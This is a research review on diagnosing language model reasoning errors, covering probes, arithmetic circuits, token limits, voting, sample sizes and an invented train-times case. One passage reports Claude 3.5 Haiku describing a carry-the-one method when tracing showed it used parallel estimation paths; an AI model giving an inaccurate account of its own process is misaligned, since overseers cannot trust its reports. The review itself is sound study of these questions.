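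Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is, and drew 1,000 samples for each. The internal score showed more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples but had the highest internal score once they added it to the list.

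More samples would hardly help with those questions, even though the model does not simply lack the fact. None of the three was a reasoning model, so reasoning at length in writing might still produce some of these answers.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Probes are worse at detecting self-consistent errors than errors that vary between samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for varying ones, on the same set of science questions. Adding a probe on the activations of a different, larger model as it read the Llama model's answers raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to 0.87.

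This could mean that an error is easier to detect with a probe on an outside model, but the outside model may just have more scientific knowledge. On answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on that model scored 0.83. Used alone, probes on outside models scored 0.81 at 3 billion parameters and about 0.87 at 70 billion or more. Combining the two kinds of probe helped even when the outside models were small, so a different model seems to add something besides extra knowledge.

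Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation of why some errors are hard to detect. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. It may give Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace when it has no information about her, so its answer is a guess. To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as driven by association if the block changed the model's output more than it did for an average correct answer.

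Detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors driven by association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its statement is true. Part of the similarity between association-driven errors and right answers comes from the method, which selected those errors by a property that right answers share. But replacing other activations that weren't used in the selection gave the same pattern.

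Their conclusion also makes it less clear what Orgad and colleagues' probe detected. It may have detected how well grounded an answer was rather than whether it was true, and better-grounded answers would often be true.

Lindsey and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced one such error in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. By default, a group of its internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret) pushes it to reply that it can't answer. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress that group. Karpathy's name activated these familiar-name features even though the model did not know his papers. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the model declined to answer. This is better evidence of a faulty procedure than a probe could give,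 because changing the suspected cause changed the answer. However, such interventions often had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues say they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues used patching to study how models solve short arithmetic problems in a single pass. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's correct answers. Of the most important neurons, 91% fitted simple patterns. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely. When the correct result is 158, the weak effects of many such neurons combine to favour that number.

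Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell no further because other patterns still pushed towards the right answer. Problems the model got wrong matched more of these pattern neurons than problems it got right, but the combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. The errors therefore did not come from having too few patterns, and no single rule caused them.

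Researchers disagree about how orderly the models' method of addition is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is around 92 and the other works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one.

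The most detailed account of an arithmetic error comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum from left to right. Each digit depends on a carry from columns that the model has not written yet. Wen and colleagues describe what those columns contribute as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51, so the carry is 1.

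They propose that the model estimates Φ with a typical error, σ, of about 0.05. An estimate that should be 1.51 will almost never fall below 1 or reach 2, but one that should be 1.95 will reach 2 about 16% of the time. The measured errors followed this pattern fairly well, rising steeply near whole numbers (R² = 0.80).

Probes recovered the last digit of a column's sum 98.6% of the time. Combining that reading with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time. Combining the true column sum with the probe's estimate of the carry gave the right digit 90.5% of the time, so the carry was the weaker part.

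Wen and colleagues also pushed the final activations from a typical "4" towards a typical "5", and the output changed to 5. This is weak evidence about carrying, because moving activations towards those that produce a 5 should produce a 5 whatever they represent. Their claim that the model keeps the correct information also needs qualifying, because a correction method based only on the model's own activations repaired about 30% of the wrong digits, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%.

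The error in the estimate can be the same on every attempt, although Wen and colleagues call it noise. Given the same problem and the same digits written so far, the model does the same calculation. Random sampling may sometimes pick the other digit, but a vote would still produce the wrong one. An error can therefore survive voting and still be a computational limitation, because the model is following a sound rule. If the model added from the right and wrote down each carry, it would not need to estimate Φ.

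Larger models make similar errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) looked for two kinds of mistake in long additions: misaligning the numbers, and getting the carry wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10. These made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An imprecise estimate would produce the carrying mistakes, but nobody looked inside these models to check whether that was the cause.

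The account does not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 products. In the columns towards the right, small Qwen models' wrong digits mostly had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

### Several procedures in one network

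A model can also contain more than one procedure for the same task. The clearest examples come from tiny networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and others found that such a network can learn a general method, turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, but that answers it memorised earlier in training keep interfering until later training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic interference" and count it as an auxiliary factor, because the network fails despite having a sound method.

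Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that use another method. They place the numbers on a circle and take the point halfway between the two being added. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, the halfway point is the centre of the circle for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. One network avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle was closer together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

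Millière and Rathkopf cite this study to show that a weaker procedure might interfere with a better one. The figures for this network show the opposite, with flawed procedures compensating for each other's errors. Whether they count as different procedures depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures carry out the same abstract algorithm, which combines approximate information about remainders.

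Larger networks may do something similar. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that answers questions about months by adding remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or by 10, and combines these with other remainders to get 14.

### Knowledge that is missing or does not fit together

Sometimes a model has learned a fact in a form that works for only one kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

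Fame could explain part of that gap, since far more text starts from the celebrity. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, always with the name first. When asked who composed the piece, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they did not lack the rule that if A is B, then B is A.

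The usual explanation is that training to predict the next token strengthens the link from the name to the description but does little for the reverse link. Consistent with this, Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that models answered reversed questions far better when their training also included text in reverse order. A reasoning model could sometimes find the answer by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother. The error would then be resource-limited, even though the model's stored knowledge is stronger in one direction.

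In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a whole domain is consistent. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. But when two routes reached the same junction with the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations, although the same ones were valid for both. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist and could not be built. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns reduced the success rate of a model trained on the shortest routes to about two thirds. Models trained on random routes did much better.

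A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same idea to physics in 2025. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' positions well. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The formula that best described its predictions differed from Newton's law of gravity and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned ways of continuing orbits that did not depend on a single law.

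### When is a faulty representation a finding?

The taxi study measured incoherence without probes. It worked because Vafa and colleagues could specify exactly what a coherent map requires and count how often the models' answers violated those requirements. Wen and colleagues could also compare the model's estimate with a known value, the true carry. In such cases, an experiment can refute the claim that a representation is defective.

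When the only evidence is that an error recurs and a probe has trouble detecting it, "genuine reasoning error" is closer to a label than an explanation. A model that never learned the fact would produce the same results. *Too Consistent to Detect* leaves the causes of self-consistent errors open, suggesting misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training.

Behaviour alone can sometimes identify a cause of error. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A shortage of steps can't explain that difference, since the 29-letter list is shorter.

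Two models can both fail to produce the right answer in 1,000 samples, even though one ranks it first internally and the other doesn't. Their behaviour doesn't reveal this difference. The first model might need only a better way of choosing among answers, while the second might have to learn the fact.

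## How can the tests be combined to classify a given inconsistency?

Each test leaves several explanations open, but running the tests in a sensible order can rule many of them out. Quick checks of the test itself come first, because a bad question or a cut-off answer would make every later result misleading. Tests that keep the model's weights the same come next. The last two are trying a larger model, which is a different reasoner, and probing, which needs access to the weights.

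The table lists the changes in that order. To use it, an experimenter needs many questions like the one that exposed the inconsistency, and measures accuracy on them before and after each change.

| Change | Accuracy improves | No change | Accuracy gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the question or the norm | The test was at fault | The question was probably fair | The new wording is unclear, or the old one gave the answer away |
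| Raise the output limit | The limit was cutting off answers | The model had enough room | Further reasoning replaces right answers with wrong ones |
| Re-encode the input | The old form made information hard to use | The form is probably not the main problem | The new form is unfamiliar |
| Get the model to write more reasoning | At least some errors were resource-limited | The model lacks a fact or follows a faulty rule, or needs far more tokens | Longer reasoning brings in distractions or slips |
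| Vote over repeated samples | Wrong answers scatter | The model repeats its answers, or gains and losses cancel out | One wrong answer is more common than the right one |
| Supply correct intermediate answers | The model goes wrong before the final step | The final step is probably at fault | The supplied answers distract the model |
| Try a larger model | The larger model has more capacity or a better rule | Neither model has what the task needs | The larger model has learned a competing habit |
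| Probe the model, then alter the activations under suspicion | Those activations contribute to the error | They don't matter, or another part does the same job | Those activations were helping |

An improvement doesn't prove that the experimenter has found the only cause. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a change at an early stage also alters everything after it. For example, spacing out the letters of a word changes the tokens but also gives the model more tokens to work with.

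### Cut-off answers

A scoring program usually marks a cut-off answer as wrong, so the cutoff is easy to miss. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of GPQA questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 0.5%. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that Gemini solved 67% of a set of competition problems without reasoning but 17% when a limit interrupted its reasoning. Someone who overlooked the limit might conclude that reasoning itself lowered the score.

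The usual remedy is to raise the limit until the answers stop changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another test in that paper, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one. But the right limit depends on the questions. Althoubi found that a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off under 1% of answers on MATH-500 but up to 11% on a harder competition. Sometimes no limit is high enough. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used up its output allowance before it finished answering, and its reasoning grew to use any extra tokens.

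Another option is to leave out the cut-off answers, but they tend to come from harder questions. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model limited to 512 tokens got 99.0% of its finished GSM8K answers right and 31.8% of its cut-off ones. The 99.0% is a poor guide to how the model would have done on the questions it didn't finish.

### Supplying the missing steps

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones to find where 12 models that work with images went wrong. They gave the models correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or none. Without any answers, the models scored lowest on the tasks classed as cognitive, at 41%. Correct answers raised this to 72% and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three quarters of the errors remained even with correct answers, so more of the difficulty in those tasks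 lay in the final step.

To measure how much one step matters, they calculated the share of failures that supplying it recovers:

S = (b − a)/(1 − a)

Here a is the accuracy without help and b is the accuracy with that step supplied. In one example with six steps, supplying the second step raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, so S is 0.38/0.73, or 52%. The fifth step had the lowest accuracy on its own, so an experimenter who looked only for the model's weakest step would have picked the wrong one.

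Supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps also raised accuracy on cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models. Some of the benefit of supplying a step may come from showing the model how to divide the task. A wrong answer is a useful control for this, and Boman suggests irrelevant text of the same length as a second control.

### An invented case, from inconsistency to verdict

In an invented example, a travel company asks a model which of two trains arrives first, and it names the 22:10. When asked which arrives last, it names the 22:10 again. An experimenter writes a program to generate 400 such pairs of questions with new times, and counts a pair as right only if both answers are right. In 100 of the pairs, one train arrives before midnight and the other after.

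Three people answer a sample of the questions and agree with the program, so the questions and the norm seem sound. The output limit cut off an answer in 17% of the ordinary pairs, so the experimenter raises the limit. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the model answers correctly. In the voting row and those below it, the model reasons for about 1,000 tokens.

| Condition | 300 ordinary pairs | 100 midnight pairs | All pairs |
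|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 60 | 4 | 46 |
| Higher output limit, about 250 reasoning tokens | 72 | 4 | 55 |
| Digits spaced out | 73 | 5 | 56 |
| About 1,000 reasoning tokens | 98 | 6 | 75 |
| About 4,000 reasoning tokens | 99 | 3 | 75 |
| Vote over 11 samples | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Correct arrival times supplied | 100 | 4 | 76 |
| Correct arrival times and dates supplied | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Larger model, no help | 100 | 88 | 97 |

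Longer reasoning almost eliminates the errors on ordinary pairs, so the original inconsistency, which came from an ordinary pair, was resource-limited. It hardly reduces the errors on midnight pairs. On those, the model now names the wrong train as first and the other as last, so its answers are coherent but wrong, and voting makes them wrong every time.

The model does no better on the midnight pairs when given the arrival times, so it isn't miscalculating those times. It does improve when given the dates, but not when given irrelevant dates, such as those of the trains' last repairs. The model apparently compares 23:40 with 00:15 as if both were on the same day. As far as these tests can show, this is a genuine reasoning error. It still counts as one even though the larger model has mostly learned to keep track of the day. With access to the weights, the experimenter could also check whether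 the smaller model represents the day of arrival at all.

### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a change in accuracy. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, it reduces to

n = 7.85 × V/d²

where d is the size of the change and V is the variance, across questions, of the score after the change minus the score before it. If a share u of the questions go from wrong to right and a share w go from right to wrong, V is u + w − (u − w)².

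Suppose the move to 1,000 reasoning tokens corrected 24% of the invented pairs and spoiled 4%. V is then 0.24, and 48 pairs are enough to detect the 20-point gain. Now suppose spacing out the digits corrected 6% and spoiled 5%. Detecting that one-point gain would take about 8,600 pairs. With 400 pairs, the experimenter can say only that the effect probably lies between a two-point loss and a four-point gain. Showing that a change makes no difference takes far more data than showing that it makes a large one.

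When a test has few questions, sampling several answers to each makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, drawing ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, treating related questions as independent understates the uncertainty. On a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the uncertainty look about a third of its true size. Counting several rewordings of one question separately causes the same problem.

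A model that fails every sampled attempt may still have some chance of success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the rule that if none of N samples is right, the true success rate is probably below 3/N, or about 2.3% for 128 samples. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will solve the whole problem only 0.24% of the time, so it will probably fail all 128 attempts, but testing the steps separately would show that it can do each one.

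### Comparisons that mislead

An experimenter who raises a model's reasoning token limit may wrongly assume that the model reasoned for longer. In Kraishan's study of biases, DeepSeek R1 averaged 1,555 reasoning tokens at a limit of 1,024 and 1,617 at a limit eight times as high.

Differences in training can look like differences in capacity. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine dates of historical events, and counted only questions for which a model reliably knew every date and could answer each part. Three models of similar size were 88% to 90% reliable on single facts, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts. Each failure rate comes from 25 questions or fewer, but a controlled experiment supports the point. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers cut one model's failures on four-fact questions from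 69.8% to 24.5%, while training the same model to imitate worked reasoning raised them to 76.9%.

When accuracy is already high, even a large improvement looks small. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but adds only one point. The share of failures recovered shows the improvement better, but measuring it requires enough failures. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) left out Qwen3.5-9B's results on GSM8K because the model got only about 15 of 1,319 questions wrong (1.1%).

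Memorised questions can hide an error, as Fascendini and colleagues showed with altered riddles. Generating new questions guards against this. For example, Wang and colleagues invented a code in which the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. In this code, 3 steps forward ("ad") and 33 steps back ("ef") add up to 30 steps back ("ec"). That sum is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

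### Long logic chains and contradictions

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) applied part of this procedure to 16 open-weight models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They gave the models chains of made-up terms (if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on), said that X₀ holds, and asked whether the last term is true. They excluded trials that hit a length limit. All seven models without extended reasoning got every 128-link chain right, and seven of the nine reasoning models scored at least 95%. One of those perfect scores is based on only three trials, because the rest exceeded the limit.

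The models did much worse when a statement that X₂ is false was added to a chain of only five links. The expected answer was "Indeterminate", because the premises contradict each other. The models without extended reasoning almost never gave that answer, and the reasoning models gave it 7.5% to 72.5% of the time. Neither the length of the chain nor cut-off answers can explain the poor performance.

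But the study has a problem at the first step of the procedure, because the right answer to every chain without a contradiction was "True". A model that always answers "True" would get all of those right and all the contradictions wrong, which is almost exactly how the seven models without extended reasoning performed. The prompt also had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, including the one in question. Islam and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for a better balance of answers and different prompts.

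The study also omitted later steps. The seven models could write no more than 128 tokens, so their scores don't show how they would do with more room to reason. Each model answered each prompt only once, with randomness switched off, so it is unknown whether the errors would persist under a majority vote over repeated answers. Model size doesn't settle the question either, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 7.5% on the contradictions while a much smaller one scored 67.5%. The models did fail under the study's scoring rule, but it is too early to call these failures genuine reasoning errors.

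### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues tried to classify errors from a single attempt at each question, using the probabilities a model gives to candidate tokens. They calculated measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens, for the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, the first 256, and so on. A simple classifier used these measures to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

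Thoria and colleagues studied 23 settings, mostly pairings of a model with a test. In 14, some early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole. They call this committed failure, because the model seems to settle on a wrong path early, after which further text adds only noise. In the other nine, the complete reasoning predicted failure best, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty.

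The paper reports that 20 of the 23 settings behaved as predicted, but this is weaker support than it sounds. The 14 committed settings had to fit the prediction because they were classified as committed for showing an advantage for the early part. The average advantage was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the distinction is right, committed errors should repeat across samples and remain after a vote, while other errors should vary from sample to sample. Thoria and colleagues examined repeated samples in only three settings, one of them committed. In all three, disagreement between samples was a much better sign of error than uncertainty within one attempt, so the label "committed" does not yet justify skipping repeated sampling. The label also doesn't describe a model as a whole, since GPT-OSS-20B showed persistent uncertainty on school mathematics and committed failure on competition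 problems.

### When the verdict is mixed

The tests often give different results for the same model. Yu and colleagues checked 251 apparent failures to combine known facts and found that 28% were problems of format or scoring, not real errors. Extended reasoning in Qwen3-8B corrected 70% to 75% of the failures, depending on the number of facts, so many of the real errors were resource-limited. One type of question remained difficult even with reasoning on. The model failed 53.1% of questions that asked which events came after a given one, compared with 4.0% of those that asked it to put events in order.

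A single label would hide these differences, and an average can too. In the invented case, overall accuracy stayed at 75% when the experimenter took a vote, although accuracy rose to 100% on the ordinary pairs and fell to zero on the midnight pairs. A profile that lists each test's result for each type of question is more useful because it also suggests what to do. An engineer who read only "resource-limited" might pay for 4,000 reasoning tokens per question and still get nearly every midnight pair wrong. The profile shows that 1,000 tokens are enough for the ordinary pairs and that the midnight pairs need dates.

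## Does an error that more computation cannot fix show a defect?

In the invented case of the train times, the model kept treating 23:40 and 00:15 as times on the same day, however long it reasoned. It is natural to conclude that its rule for comparing times is faulty. The argument behind that conclusion has four steps:

1. A limit excuses an error only if relaxing the limit would remove the error.
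2. This error remains when the experimenter relaxes the limit.
3. So the limit does not excuse the error.
4. So one of the model's rules or representations is at fault.

Step 1 is nearly right, but it fails when two limits hold a model back at once. GPT-4o mini, for example, became much better at counting letters in long strings only when each letter was a separate token and it also wrote out its working. Someone who relaxed only one of these limits would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

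Step 2 covers every larger compute budget, but an experimenter can test only a few. One who stops too early can miss a late gain like Claude Opus 5.5's in the thermal experiments.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a shortage of computation is only one possible excuse. The argument also needs the premise that nothing outside the model's rules and representations explains the error. Nobody can prove this, but an experimenter can make it likely by testing the other explanations.

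### Other explanations for a persistent error

An error may persist because the experimenter increased the wrong resource. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) gives a mathematical example, using artificial languages with a tree-like structure. A model needs exponentially less memory to reproduce such a language exactly if it uses the memory for reasoning instead of for more of the earlier text. Lengthening the text might therefore change little, even though a small amount of reasoning would solve the problem. This objection is convincing only when it specifies a resource that the experimenter can then increase, because otherwise it applies equally to every error.

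An error may also persist because the model never learned to use extra computation. Millière and Rathkopf note that developers train reasoning models specifically to benefit from it, so a model without that training might write more without reasoning better. An experimenter can get around this by having a program pass the model one step at a time, as in the twenty-disk puzzle. If the model then succeeds, it had a sound rule for each step but no good way of organising the steps, which is still a shortcoming but not the one the error suggested. If it fails on a single step even when given everything it needs, lack of practice at long reasoning can't be the reason.

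Some problems, such as making hundreds of linked beliefs coherent, are too large to solve with any feasible amount of computation. Even a model with perfect rules would make errors on them. For these problems, the experimenter should shrink the problem instead of adding computation, because a sound rule should work on cases small enough to finish. Comparing two arrival times is already a very small problem, so size can't explain the error about midnight.

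The model may also have interpreted the question differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. They may have treated the change as a mistake and answered the original riddle, but they still gave that answer when the text stressed that the surgeon was a man, which makes this explanation unlikely.

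Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. These people can reason, so Grzankowski and colleagues argue that similar errors don't show that a model can't. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the narrower criticism that the model gave a remembered answer instead of reading the question.

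Finally, the information may never have reached the model. Grzankowski and colleagues explain the "strawberry" miscount this way, calling it more like a limit of perception than of thought. Their explanation is doubtful, because models have a lot of information about spelling. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could spell more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words.

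Another of their tests is a better example of missing information. GPT-4 had to replace every letter in a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard. It got none of 100 sentences right, even when it wrote out its working. Describing the keyboard in the prompt raised this to 1%, and listing the replacement for every letter raised it to 12%. These scores understate the improvement, because one wrong letter was enough to fail a sentence. The median number of single-character corrections a sentence needed fell from 18 to 8 with the description and to 4 with the list. So missing information probably caused most of the wrong letters, and something else caused the rest.

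### Right answers from a bad rule

The opposite inference, that a model's rule must be sound because more computation removed the error, is just as risky. A vote can produce the right answer even when most of a model's methods are bad, and longer reasoning can hide a weakness.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview common and rare versions of the same tasks. Earlier models had done much worse on the rare versions. o1-preview scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, which is less common. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

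That might only mean that second letters take more work to find. Simple codes give a fairer comparison, because moving every letter back 12 places in the alphabet is no more complex than moving it back 13, but the 13-place code is more than 100 times as common online. When the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, o1-preview decoded both about equally well, though it again used far more tokens for the rare code. When the message was less likely text, it did worse on the rare code, so the extra computation had made up for its weakness on rare codes without removing it.

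If an error pattern seems to have disappeared, an experimenter can make the problems harder and see whether it returns. For example, o1-preview seemed to sort words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word on the list began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order.

### Competence under ideal conditions

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. Auxiliary factors can make performance worse than competence, as when a test demands a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. They cite a study in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. Answering requires judging grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from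 being sensitive to it, and models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences.

Millière and Rathkopf also count test-time computational bottlenecks, which are limits on how much processing a model can do before it answers. They compare these to the position of a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. Their clearest example involves no extra writing. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat part of its internal calculation as often as the experimenter chooses. It read about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". With few repetitions, Huginn preferred "jars" as the missing word, and with more it preferred "glow sticks". (Their remaining kind of auxiliary factor is interference between procedures inside a network.)

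Researchers could excuse any failure by saying that conditions were not ideal. Millière himself raises this problem in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), written with Cameron Buckner. They report the concern that claims about performance limits need independent evidence, because researchers could otherwise invent limits to save a theory from bad results. Kahneman made much the same complaint about the defence lawyer's pleas. Independent evidence of this kind is rare even in research on people.

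Millière and Rathkopf answer that the most direct way to check for an auxiliary factor is to look inside the model. This is good advice where possible, but many models are closed and internal evidence is often ambiguous. Behaviour can also test an excuse if the excuse is specific enough. Hu and Frank's explanation predicts that removing the demand for a judgement will improve the result, so finding no change would have counted against it. The claim that the model could succeed under better conditions can't be tested this way because it makes no specific prediction.

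The better conditions also must not supply the ability being tested. In the train example, the model succeeded when the prompt gave the arrival dates. This shows that it can compare dates, but not that it could have worked them out itself.

### Is a habit from training an excuse?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues propose explaining models' errors by the task they were trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where that should be irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when they were ordinary sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words, using a common code that shifts each letter 13 places. As with the lists of 29 and 30 letters, GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with how common the right number is in text (rank correlation 0.84)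 than with how large it is (0.70), so a shortage of steps is again a poor explanation.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a coded text, so the last term should make no difference. But if the model's reading of the letters is uncertain, several messages remain possible, and the last term then favours the most common one. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a similar one by 4 to 1, but the similar word is 20 times as common. The odds are then 5 to 1 for the wrong word. If a more reliable reading of the letters favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 50 to 1 for the right word.

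Favouring common text can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty. This makes some of GPT-4's errors look reasonable, such as decoding the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth", but it doesn't excuse the worst ones. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in the rare 12-place code, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". No shift of the alphabet could turn the coded form of "exactly", which has seven letters, into "prepared", which has eight. GPT-4 had replaced the evidence with likely text instead of using likelihood to help interpret it.

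McCoy and colleagues compare such habits to the human taste for fatty food, which was useful when that food was scarce but can now do harm. Explaining where a habit came from doesn't justify it, and they claim only that some tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. We also can't tell from the training task alone which rules a model learned. Predicting the next word sometimes means completing a logical argument, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, so this training could also teach logic.

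Even if a habit was the best policy in training, whether it is still rational depends on the problems the model now faces. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we should ask in which environments a strategy works, rather than whether it is rational in general. If 5% of the training problems contained an irrelevant number, a model that always used every number would get 95% of them right, assuming it made no other mistakes. A model that checked each number for relevance might get 94%, because it would sometimes discard a number that mattered. On a test where half the problems contain an irrelevant number, the first model would get 50% and the second would still get 94%.

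Good performance in training therefore doesn't excuse errors on the new test, although those errors matter little to someone who uses the model only for textbook problems. We also can't assume the policy was ever the best one, since training only has to find weights that do well.

Even a good way of deliberating will produce some bad answers. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), Thorstad argues for judging a way of deliberating separately from the behaviour it leads to. On this view, using every number in a problem could be a reasonable habit for a model, even though subtracting the small kiwis from the total is still a mistake.

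### Does reading in order make bias inevitable?

A much stronger excuse would be that no model of this kind could avoid the error. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove this for three biases: favouring early information, following irrelevant anchors, and giving answers that depend on the order of the material. A transformer's calculation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it, so early tokens have more chances to affect the result. In a one-layer model that spreads attention evenly, the first of three tokens receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, units of attention, and the last receives 1/3.

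The proof about early information shows only that if a model's output depends on position, rearranging some input will change some output. Any competent model meets that condition, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. This doesn't establish a bias, because it doesn't show that order matters where it shouldn't or that the earliest item gains an advantage. The proof also relies on a false lemma that earlier positions always receive more attention. For example, if the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the first, and the third gives 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to each of the others, the second token receives 1.7 units in total and the first receives 1.2.

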